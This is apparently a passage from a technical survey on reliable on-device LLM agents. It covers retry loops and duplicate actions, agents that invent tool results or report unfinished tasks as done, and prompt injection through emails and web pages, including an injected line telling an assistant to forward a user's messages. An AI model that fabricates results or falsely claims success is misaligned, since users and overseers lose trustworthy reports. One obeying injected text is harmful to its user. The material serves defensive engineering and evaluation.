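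Woo and colleagues then had the harness add a note restating the failed call and its error, with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. Replacing the failed call with this note helped most models but not Llama. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases with no note, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the harness kept the call and put the note in a new user message. Woo's note repeats the call's arguments, which Gumaan's description leaves out, so the two results do not directly conflict. A developer still has to test any such remedy on the model that will ship. Putting a tool's error text in a user message also gives that text the user's authority, which an attacker could exploit.

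Very large models also repeat calls. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, counted the question-answering tasks in which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 29%, 36% and 46% of tasks on three datasets. On the third, the rate rose to 67% when the search tool used only its top result. In one transcript, the agent searched for "What were the occupations of John Schlesinger?", received an error and sent the identical search again.

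GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 40% of tasks on one dataset and about 3% or fewer on the other four, while GPT-4.1-mini and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 stayed below 3% on all five. Gemini's repeat rates on the three datasets fell to between 0% and 6% when it planned all its calls at the start and planned again only after a failure. A developer could try this harness change on a phone, though Otani and colleagues did not test small models.

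### Step caps, loop detectors and temperature

A step cap ends the task after a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever the cause of the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes 68 endless loops in the code of real agents, all of which lacked a firm limit such as a retry cap, a call budget or a timeout. One program prompted the model for a plan until it could parse the reply, so it would run indefinitely with a small model that never produced a parseable plan.

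A low cap also stops agents that are working normally. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six larger models with a cap of 15 on tasks whose reference solutions had a median of seven calls. The agents reached the cap in 23% of runs in which nothing had gone wrong, and in 25% to 32% of runs with an injected fault. Reaching the cap is therefore weak evidence of a loop. A developer can set the cap from the lengths of successful runs.

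A loop detector can act sooner. In the design in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each call's tool name and arguments and compares it with those of the last few steps. If the same hash appears a set number of times, the harness breaks the loop. Two details matter in practice:

- The harness should sort the arguments by name first, so that a change of order does not hide a repeat.
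- It should clear its list after a successful change, because an agent may rightly call `find_events` with the same arguments before and after moving a meeting.

Exact matching misses many loops. Between 12.5% and 22.2% of Kraishan's faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but only 0.8% to 1.8% contained three consecutive calls with identical arguments. Exact matching would also have missed the repeated calls by Gumaan's agent once the ban made it add pieces of the error message to each call. A second counter, for consecutive failures of the same tool, would catch these cases. It should ignore successful calls so that an agent can still message three people in a row.

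*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that when the detector fires, the system should tell the user what the agent has completed, why it stopped and what the user can do, and should save the state of the task. In the calendar example, it should tell the user that the meeting has moved but Ana has not received a message.

Raising the temperature can also break a loop, because the model may then sample a different call from the same input. But it affects every token, and in the earlier calendar example it made the wrong dates more likely. A harness that raises the temperature should do so for only one pass after a failure, and should check the new call as strictly as any other. The studies by Gumaan and by Woo and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so they do not show how well raising the temperature works.

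### When a retry does harm

Suppose an agent sends Ana €40. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost, and the harness records only a timeout. It would record the same timeout if the request had never reached the bank. If the agent tries again, Ana may receive €80. A loop detector that counts calls after they run catches the repeat too late, so the harness has to check for repeats before it runs any call that changes or sends something.

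*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent cloud models on simulated services for payments, email and similar work, with instructions to do everything exactly once. When the software that sends the requests retried them automatically, the share of faulty runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked for it before trying again, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the first request was still on its way, checking found nothing, and even the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

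The most effective remedy in Li's tests was an idempotency key, a unique label sent with each intended action. The service performs the action once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry, so it is safer for the harness to create the key and reuse it.

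If a tool accepts no key, the harness can check whether the action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this on a task that included sending one welcome message. When faults were frequent, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the prompt told the other agent to retry without checking. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the version that could retry. On a phone, the harness can usually ask the user, so it is reasonable never to retry such calls automatically when their outcome is unknown.

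The check should compare the details that identify the action, here the payee and the amount. If the model rewords the payment reference on its second attempt, the calls no longer match exactly, but Ana still receives the money twice.

These findings suggest different rules for calls that only read data and calls that change or send something:

| What went wrong | Call that only reads | Call that changes or sends something |
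|---|---|---|
| The service was busy and did not run the call | Wait, then retry | Wait, then retry |
| The call timed out and its outcome is unknown | Retry, up to a limit | Retry with the same key; without one, check for the effect and ask the user |
| An argument was wrong | Let the model correct it | Let the model correct it, then repeat all checks |
| The tool refused permission | Stop and tell the user | Stop and tell the user |

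To apply these rules, the harness has to identify the kind of error, and the wording of an error message is a poor guide. Woo and colleagues wrote rules to classify errors by their text. On an unseen benchmark, these led to the right advice for 30% of explicit errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. Developers who write their own tools can instead have each tool return the kind of error as a separate field.

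## Detecting invented results and false reports

When a tool call fails and the agent stops with an error message, the user at least knows that something went wrong. An agent can also hide the failure behind an answer that no tool result supports. On the phone from the earlier example, this could happen in four ways:

| Behaviour | Example | Why it is worse than an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as if a tool had run when none did | The user asks when the budget review is, and the agent replies "Wednesday at 2 pm" without opening the calendar | The user takes a guess for a calendar entry and has no reason to check it |
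| Writing the tool's output itself | After a call to `find_events`, the model goes on to write a result with event number 5530 | The invented number stays in the input, and a later call may change a real event that has it |
| Stating a value that a failed tool did not return | The calendar returns the event with its room hidden, and the agent names a room | The correct date and time make the invented room more believable |
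| Reporting an unfinished task as done | The agent moves the meeting, fails to message Ana and reports both as done | The user does not message Ana, who turns up on Tuesday |

### Answers without a tool result

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on tasks with simulated tools, such as weather and calendar requests. The main aim was to measure how one wrong argument affects the final answer, so the test harness intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. Some agents never ran a tool, so the swap cannot explain their answers. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but stated a result that only a tool could supply.

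| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, quantised | 61% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's rule missed about a third of the fabrications that a language model judge identified, though it rarely flagged an honest answer.

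Much of this behaviour came from a fault in the harness. The prompt asked the model to write either an action, which is a tool call, or a final answer. The harness set no stop sequence (a piece of text that makes the runtime stop generating), so the following could happen:

1. The model writes a call to `get_weather` for London.
2. Nothing stops generation, so the model continues with a final answer, such as "It is 14 °C in London".
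3. The parser looks for a final answer first. It finds one, ends the task and never runs the call.

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without an executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. The same cause is likely for the 8-billion-parameter Hermes, but it is unconfirmed because Gurram did not have step-by-step logs for the open models. Some evidence for it comes from Qwen2.5-14B, which called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through native function calling, the call format built into its interface.

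Word-matching scorers, which overrated Santillana's larger model, can also miss invented results. On 306 tasks without swapped arguments, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with such a scorer, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the calls, their arguments and the reported values. An agent that invents results can also seem to reject wrong arguments, because they have no effect if it never runs the call. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Gemini 2.0 Flash had seemed to reject 95% of the swapped arguments.

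### Values that a failed tool did not return

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. Its benchmark has 1,024 items, each asking for a value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance. The harness forced the model to call the tool and always returned an unusable result, even on retries. The main analysis covers the 688 items in which the tool was described as providing the requested value.

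An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value without warning that it might be wrong, or if it gave a false reason for having none. For example, an agent might claim that it has no access to account balances when its tool exists to look them up. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, gave dishonest answers to 14.1% of items overall, with large differences between types of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest answers |
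|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated data | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The model reported every failure honestly when the status was "error". Rates of false reporting were highest when something else appeared in place of the expected value.

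These results come from a prompt with an instruction to base the answer on what the tool returned. Without that instruction, the overall rate was 10.2%. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, the rate was 24.7%, although that test used a simpler procedure.

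Sethi and colleagues then compared three changes to their own prompt. Adding an instruction to check the tool's result lowered the rate from 14.1% to 6.5%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its result lowered it to 4.5%. The most effective change lowered it to 0.87% by requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer. They attribute this to giving the model an explicit alternative to answering. The instruction also listed redacted, empty and unreadable results as failures, which may account for part of the improvement.

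The harness can read the status line too. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the answer below it was honest in at least 99.7% of cases. Nearly half of the answers without a status line contained fabrications, so a harness should treat a missing line as a failure.

The benchmark contains no good results, so it cannot show how often the status line leads a model to reject one. Sethi and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but only with the original prompts and an instruction to check the result. A developer would have to test whether a 3-billion-parameter model writes the status line reliably.

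### Unfinished tasks reported as done

The status line covers a single lookup. In a task with several steps, the agent's final report can be false even if every tool result was clear. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight large models on simulated customer-service tasks. The agent claimed success in 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani does not treat this as the established cause, because only one set of tasks had this feature.

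The second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks in apps for email, calendars, payments and music. These tasks are closer to a phone assistant's work, though the models were older, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. In 1,879 failed runs, the agent recorded an explicit verdict on its own work, and 75.8% of those verdicts were "success". Often the agent read data several times, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. The share of failed runs judged a success was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

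Advani found that using a second language model as a judge to check the report works poorly. Advani measured this by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the customer-service runs, none of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success.

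A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better. A person who reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and the classifier did worse on types of task that were not in its training data. It could help a developer sort through test logs, but it is not accurate enough to determine what a phone reports to its user.

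More capable models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

### Size, quantisation and reasoning training

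Small size alone does not explain fabrication. In Gurram's tests, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fabricated less often than the quantised 14-billion-parameter one, and Hermes, with 8 billion, fabricated most. Size may still matter in some situations. Sethi and colleagues found higher fabrication rates in the smaller models they tested. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about program code, 7- and 8-billion-parameter models finished after about three steps on average, often without enough information, while a 72-billion-parameter model took 4.8 steps.

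Very low precision can cause fabrication. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, on 67 tasks with weather tools. It solved 54 at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and only 3 at 2 bits. In 37 of the 64 failures at 2 bits, the model answered immediately without calling a tool, and all but one of these answers made up a temperature or forecast or claimed to have sent an alert that was never sent. Fifteen repeated 7.5 °C from an example sentence in the system prompt. Developers can make such copying easy to detect by using impossible values in their examples. A 7-billion-parameter model derived from Bielik typically failed after four steps rather than immediately.

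At 3 bits and above, the limited evidence is more reassuring. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a permanently failed tool and a `report_failure` action for such cases. The 4- to 8-bit builds invented numerical answers in none of 173 runs, and the 3-bit build invented them in 3 of 38. The `report_failure` action may have helped, but its effect is unknown because every prompt included it. The 4-bit build used the action correctly in only 21 of 32 runs. With a different prompt, the 3-bit build reported a temporary fault as permanent in 31 of 32 runs.

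Neither Prejzner nor Hu ran the 16-bit originals, so their results do not show how much fabrication the first step down from 16 bits adds. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) measured a related effect against a 16-bit original. If a model already invents tool names, 4-bit quantisation multiplies the number it invents.

Training a model to reason before it acts has a clearer effect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. The model had no tools in one test and a single unrelated tool in the other. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with a missing tool, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". Besides invented results like this one, the measure also counts attempts to call a missing or unrelated tool.

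| Model | No tool: without reasoning | No tool: with reasoning | Unrelated tool: without reasoning | Unrelated tool: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 90.2% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |

The "with reasoning" figures come from separately trained versions, except for Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. When no tool was available, the 4- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had almost the same rate without reasoning, but the smaller model's rate rose far more with it.

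To test whether reasoning or the training itself raised the rate, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool tasks without a reasoning step. With no tool available, the rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% when the training required reasoning. This suggests that reasoning was the main cause. But the version that reasoned also improved much more on the training tasks, so part of the difference may reflect how far training had changed the model. Training on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the rate.

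Telling the model with the 90.2% rate to use only the tools provided lowered that rate to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Such fixes may also fail when the tools change. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that five methods reduced wrong tool choices on the tool list used for tuning but increased them once the tools had new names. For a phone agent, it is simpler to test the chosen model with reasoning on and off, including on requests that none of its tools can meet.

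The evidence for small models has large gaps. The smallest open model that Sethi and colleagues tested has about 20 billion parameters, and the studies of false completion reports mostly cover large cloud models. None of these studies measured how often a 4-bit model with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the kind phones now run, invents a value after receiving an unusable result.

### Checks in the harness

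The harness can prevent some fabrications by controlling when the model may write. It should stop generation after a tool call, or after the last one if the model may make several at once, then run the calls and add the real results before the model continues. It should also reject any output that contains both a call and a final answer. The runtime can block the marker that opens a tool result, as it blocks tokens in constrained decoding, so that the model can't write text that would look like a real tool result in later steps.

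Each tool result should include an explicit status, which the harness sets by inspecting the data. If the requested field is missing, empty, redacted, unreadable or too old, the harness should change "ok" to "error" and state the reason. The results from Sethi and colleagues suggest that this would remove most fabrication of this kind, though they did not test it. An empty result can still be a valid answer. If the user has no meetings on Friday, the tool should return "ok" with a count of zero, so the model can tell an empty calendar from a failed search.

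Next, the harness should check the claims in the answer against the log of tool results. Gurram's scoring program is a workable model. It extracts dates, times, prices, identifiers and similar values from the answer, and looks for each one in the request or the tool results. It also accepts unit conversions and simple calculations such as an average. If an answer states something about the user's calendar and the log contains no calendar result, the harness should not show the answer.

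A cruder version of this check can do more harm than good. Gurram also tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. By a rough scoring method, only 24% of the answers it withheld from GPT-4o-mini were wrong, compared with 56% of all the model's answers. The monitor had treated list numbers and parts of dates as claims.

The harness must also check where a value came from. In runs where a swapped argument reached the tool without causing an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. An agent that reports Manchester's temperature as London's gives a number that is in the log, so the harness must compare the city in the answer with the city in the call. For common requests, it is easier for the harness to fill in the city, date or price directly from the result.

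Finally, software should check whether the task is complete. The harness can inspect the final state of the calendar and the messages, as a test script would, and write the report from what it finds: "Budget review moved to Friday 11 December at 3 pm. Message to Ana Costa not sent." The model can still write the rest of the reply, but it should not be able to replace "not sent" with "sent". If an app offers no way to check an action, the harness should report the outcome as unknown.

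## Testing whose instructions the agent follows

An agent that makes valid calls and reports them honestly can still do harm if it takes its instructions from the wrong person. Suppose a user asks the phone to summarise their new emails, and one email, from a stranger, includes a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's other messages to an outside address. The harness puts the email into the model's input as a tool result. If the model then writes a call to `forward_email`, the messages are real and their IDs came from the mailbox, so only the last of the harness's four checks, which compares the call with the user's request, could stop it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads to make it act against its user or operator.

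### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions by ranking their sources. System instructions outrank the user's, which outrank text returned by tools. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) also ranks the earlier conversation, placing it between the user's message and tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. If the system prompt asks for short answers and the user asks for French, the model should answer briefly in French.

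The chat template only labels the parts of the input, so the model has to learn this order in training.

Kariyappa and Suh point out that the same email can be plain data in one task and a request in another. A model therefore can't ignore everything in a tool result that looks like an instruction. If the user wants a summary, the agent should report a sender's question about a release date. If the user wants the agent to answer the emails, it should reply to the question, although a system rule against sharing project details with outsiders still applies. The model has to find the relevant instructions, work out which prevails and write output that complies. It can fail at any of these steps. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, a model's reasoning stated that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer included it.

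### System against user

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English, and used programs to check which instruction each reply followed. They tested every pair in both directions, on 50 tasks and in 25 combinations of wording.

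A model may follow the system prompt only because it comes first. To allow for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculate the System Authority Delta (SAD):

SAD = share of conflicts in which the model follows the system instruction − share in which it follows the first instruction when both are in one user message

If a model follows the system instruction in 70% of conflicts, and the first instruction in 50% of conflicts when both come from the user, its SAD is +0.20. A value near zero means that the system role adds no authority. A negative value means that the model follows an instruction less often when the developer moves it into the system prompt.

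| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

In the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt has more authority over larger models. Google built the two sizes of Gemini Nano 4, which runs on Android, on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The same system prompt may therefore constrain an agent on one Android phone but have little authority over an agent on another, unless Google's further training has removed the difference.

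Size explains much less of the difference in scores across model families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored far below Gemma 4 E4B. Gemma 3 27B's result may come from its chat template, which has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. A developer can check the template for this before running any tests.

When system and user instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction only 10% of the time, although it met the same constraints more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the user's message began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, both Llama models followed the system instruction in at most 2% of cases. A more forceful system prompt raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

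The weakness does not seem to be a fixed limit of an 8-billion-parameter model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from Llama's internal activity, before it wrote anything, whose instructions it would follow. Their predictions were 97% accurate, compared with 80% when based only on the type and wording of the conflict. On four of the conflicts, adding a fixed vector to the activity in one layer raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53%. Compliance stayed near zero in two of the eight test cases, and stronger settings made the model repeat itself.

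These conflicts concern style and format in a single exchange without tools. They show how much authority the system prompt has, but not whether the agent would forward someone's email.

### User against tool results

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested both kinds of conflict, using 2,323 scenarios and 32 configurations of large and mid-sized models. Some configurations are the same model with different reasoning settings. In most scenarios, the conflicting instruction is in a tool result. Some of these scenarios supply the result in advance. In others, the agent works in a simulated coding, shopping or health-support system and has to call the tool that returns the injected text.

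On average, models followed the system's requirement over a conflicting one from the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's requirement over conflicting text from a tool in 69.6%. Large size alone does not protect an agent. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 followed the system over the user in 60.4% of cases and the user over tool text in 5.4%, although it could do the work, passing 97.9% of similar tool tasks that contained no injection.

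The benchmark includes no open model under 10 billion parameters. The closest are a Gemma 4 model that activates about 4 of its 26 billion parameters at a time, and two models their makers sell as light or fast versions. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5 Nano.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with reasoning | 91.2% | 83.8% |
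| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano, low reasoning | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium reasoning | 82.3% | 53.6% |

Resistance also depends on the injection's goal. Averaged over all 32 configurations, models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information and 77.7% of attempts to trigger an unauthorised action, but only 49.8% of attempts to change the format of the answer. The gap was wider for Gemma 4 26B-A4B without reasoning, which resisted 88.3% of disclosure attempts and 19.0% of format attempts.

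A test that uses only harmless format changes may therefore exaggerate the risk that the agent forwards private emails. But an agent that never forwards anything can still mislead its user. Models resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport a tool's output, so a stranger's email could easily distort the summary the user reads.

### Injections from real web pages

Researchers wrote the injections in IH-Benchmark. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for injections that people had already put online. They found about 15,400 on 11,700 pages. Many came from site owners who wanted to deter or disrupt AI crawlers, and others promoted a product or a job candidate. About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor.

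Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and gave them to 13 models to summarise. Each model received every page in four forms, and the researchers read all 5,200 outputs.

| Models | Followed the injection | Flagged it | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
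| Large, 70 billion or more | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size mostly unknown | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models followed injections most often and flagged them least often. But this group includes only three models, with 0.8, 2.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest is Llama-3.1-8B, which also gave the system prompt little authority. Medium models did better than large ones, so results did not improve steadily with size. Flagging an injection does not guarantee safety, because in six cases a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway.

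The format of the page mattered at least as much as the model. Small models followed 8.0% of injections when they received the page as plain text. HTML often shows that a passage is invisible or sits in a comment, and converting the page to plain text removes these clues. Developers have good reason to convert pages and emails to plain text on a phone, because HTML takes up far more of the limited context. A harness could reduce the risk by deleting invisible text before the conversion, though Khodayari and colleagues did not test this.

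These rates are much lower than those in IH-Benchmark. Most of the injections were fixed, generic text, and the models only had to write a summary. An attacker who knows which agent a phone runs by default could adapt the text to that agent and expect it to work on many devices.

### What a low attack rate can hide

When models received the complete web response, including code and technical headers, they followed only 0.2% of the injections. They also failed to produce a usable answer in 25.8% of runs, mostly because the input was too long, and these failures are not evidence that the models resisted the attack.

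The same problem affects agents with tools. For an injected task to succeed, the agent has to read the text, follow it and be able to carry out the task:

attack rate = P(reads the text) × P(follows it, having read it) × P(completes the task, having followed it)

Suppose an agent opens a stranger's email 90% of the time, follows half of the injections it reads, and completes 13% of tasks with dependent calls, about the same completion rate as Qwen3-1.7B. The attack rate is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.13, or 5.9%. If the developer improves the tools and the parser until the agent completes 80% of such tasks, the attack rate rises to 36%, even though the agent follows injections no more often than before.

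*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes training Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model of about 4 billion parameters, to respect the instruction hierarchy. After training, the success rate of crowd-sourced injection attacks rose from 39.5% to 57.9%, and the model's score on legitimate requests in the same test rose from 33.3% to 71.7%. The paper attributes the higher attack success rate to a trade-off between refusing too little and too much. However, the model had failed most legitimate requests before training, so some of its earlier resistance to attacks was probably inability.

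A developer can separate resistance from inability with a few additions to the test:

- Give the agent the injected task as an ordinary request from the user. If it can't complete the task then, its failure to do so under attack says nothing about whose instructions it follows.
- Check the log to confirm that the injected text reached the model. In IH-Benchmark's simulated systems, the agent made the necessary call in 98.3% of runs, but a small model may stop earlier.
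- Score the user's own task separately from the attack. McCauley and colleagues took a sample of 10,000 runs in which the model had resisted, and a language model judge rated 79% of them as completing the user's task fully and 17% substantially.
- Include long tasks. With Gemma 4 31B, Kariyappa and Suh found that compliance with a system rule to answer only in English fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of exchanges between the rule and a request for French rose from one to eight.

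The developer should run these tests on both the build that will ship and its 16-bit original. McCauley and colleagues ran their Gemma 4 models only as 4-bit builds. The 31-billion-parameter build scored 93.0% for user over tool with reasoning switched on, so a 4-bit build can score high, but without the original's score we can't tell how much rounding changed the result. None of the studies described here compares a build with its original on these conflicts. Rounding seems most likely to change the outcome when the model is almost equally likely to follow either instruction, and the change could go in either direction.

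### Stricter system prompts

The easiest remedy is to state the hierarchy in the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues found that a plain rule held in 78.3% of conflicts with the user. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A third version also required a refusal in fixed wording, and the score fell to 85.0%, partly because a model could now fail by keeping the rule but wording the refusal differently.

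Warnings about tool results helped less. Average compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose from 52.9% to 66.0% without reasoning and from 72.8% to 95.9% with it. GLM 4.7 Flash gained less than three percentage points.

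Zheng and colleagues tested a similar reminder on smaller models, instructing them to think about how the system and user prompts relate and to follow the system prompt if the two conflict. The table shows scores on the conflicts in IHEval, an earlier benchmark of the hierarchy. All the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | No reminder | With reminder | With reminder, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
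| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The reminder had almost no effect on the two models of about 4 billion parameters, which are the closest to what phones run. The best model in the table activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but it is also newer and needs memory for all 35 billion, so the table can't separate the effects of size and better training. Developers should still include the reminder, because it adds only a few tokens, but they should measure its effect on the model they will ship.

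### Training on the hierarchy

The last column of the table shows how much training can improve the scores. Zheng and colleagues used about 7,200 examples and rewrote the user's request in half of them to conflict with the system prompt. The model reasons about which instruction should take priority before it answers, and a program rewards it if the answer meets the system prompt's constraint. Qwen3-8B scored 63.5% after this training, compared with 54.0% after training on the same number of examples without conflicts.

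The training also made the Qwen models more resistant to injection attacks, even though it contained none. The success rate of these attacks fell from 49.1% to 32.6% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 54.8% to 46.8% for Qwen3-4B. However, the method requires the model to reason before each answer, which takes time on a phone. Yin and colleagues also found that training a model to reason can make it invent more tool results.

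Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B without requiring it to reason. They used five levels: platform policy (0), the developer's system prompt (1), the user's saved settings (2), the user's message (3) and tool results (4). New markers surround the text of each level, and the model adds a learned signal to every token to show its level. Training then presents pairs of replies, one that follows the higher level and one that follows the lower, and teaches the model to prefer the first by a margin:

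margin = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

Here *i* is the number of the higher-ranking level and *j* is the number of the lower-ranking one. The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 if tool text overrides platform policy, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 if it overrides the user's message. Training therefore pushes the model least on the conflict in the email example.

After training, the model correctly resolved 83.8% of conflicts, up from 24.5%, averaged over all ten pairs of levels. It wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.4%. With the same margin for every pair, it correctly resolved 81.4% of conflicts but refused 12.0% of harmless requests. For neighbouring levels, such as user and tool, the trained model correctly resolved an average of 71.9% of conflicts.

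The starting figure of 24.5% probably makes the gain look larger than it is, because the untrained model had never seen the new markers and gave no answer in about half of the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, the untrained model resolved 66.0% of them and the trained one 79.3%. They tested one base model with one training run, and did not cover agents that use tools or attackers who adapt to the defence. They warn that the ranking may not apply directly to models on devices.

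Kariyappa and Suh improved compliance without training by having the model check for conflicts separately. In the English-and-French test, Gemma 4 31B almost always recognised the conflict when asked about it directly, even in long conversations where it no longer followed the rule. One check examines the input while the model is writing, and another reviews the finished draft. The better check for each model reduced violations of system rules by 81% to 99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the check. They tested no model below 31 billion parameters. Small models flagged very few of the injections on real web pages, although they weren't asked to look for them, so a developer can't assume that a small model would check reliably.

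### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

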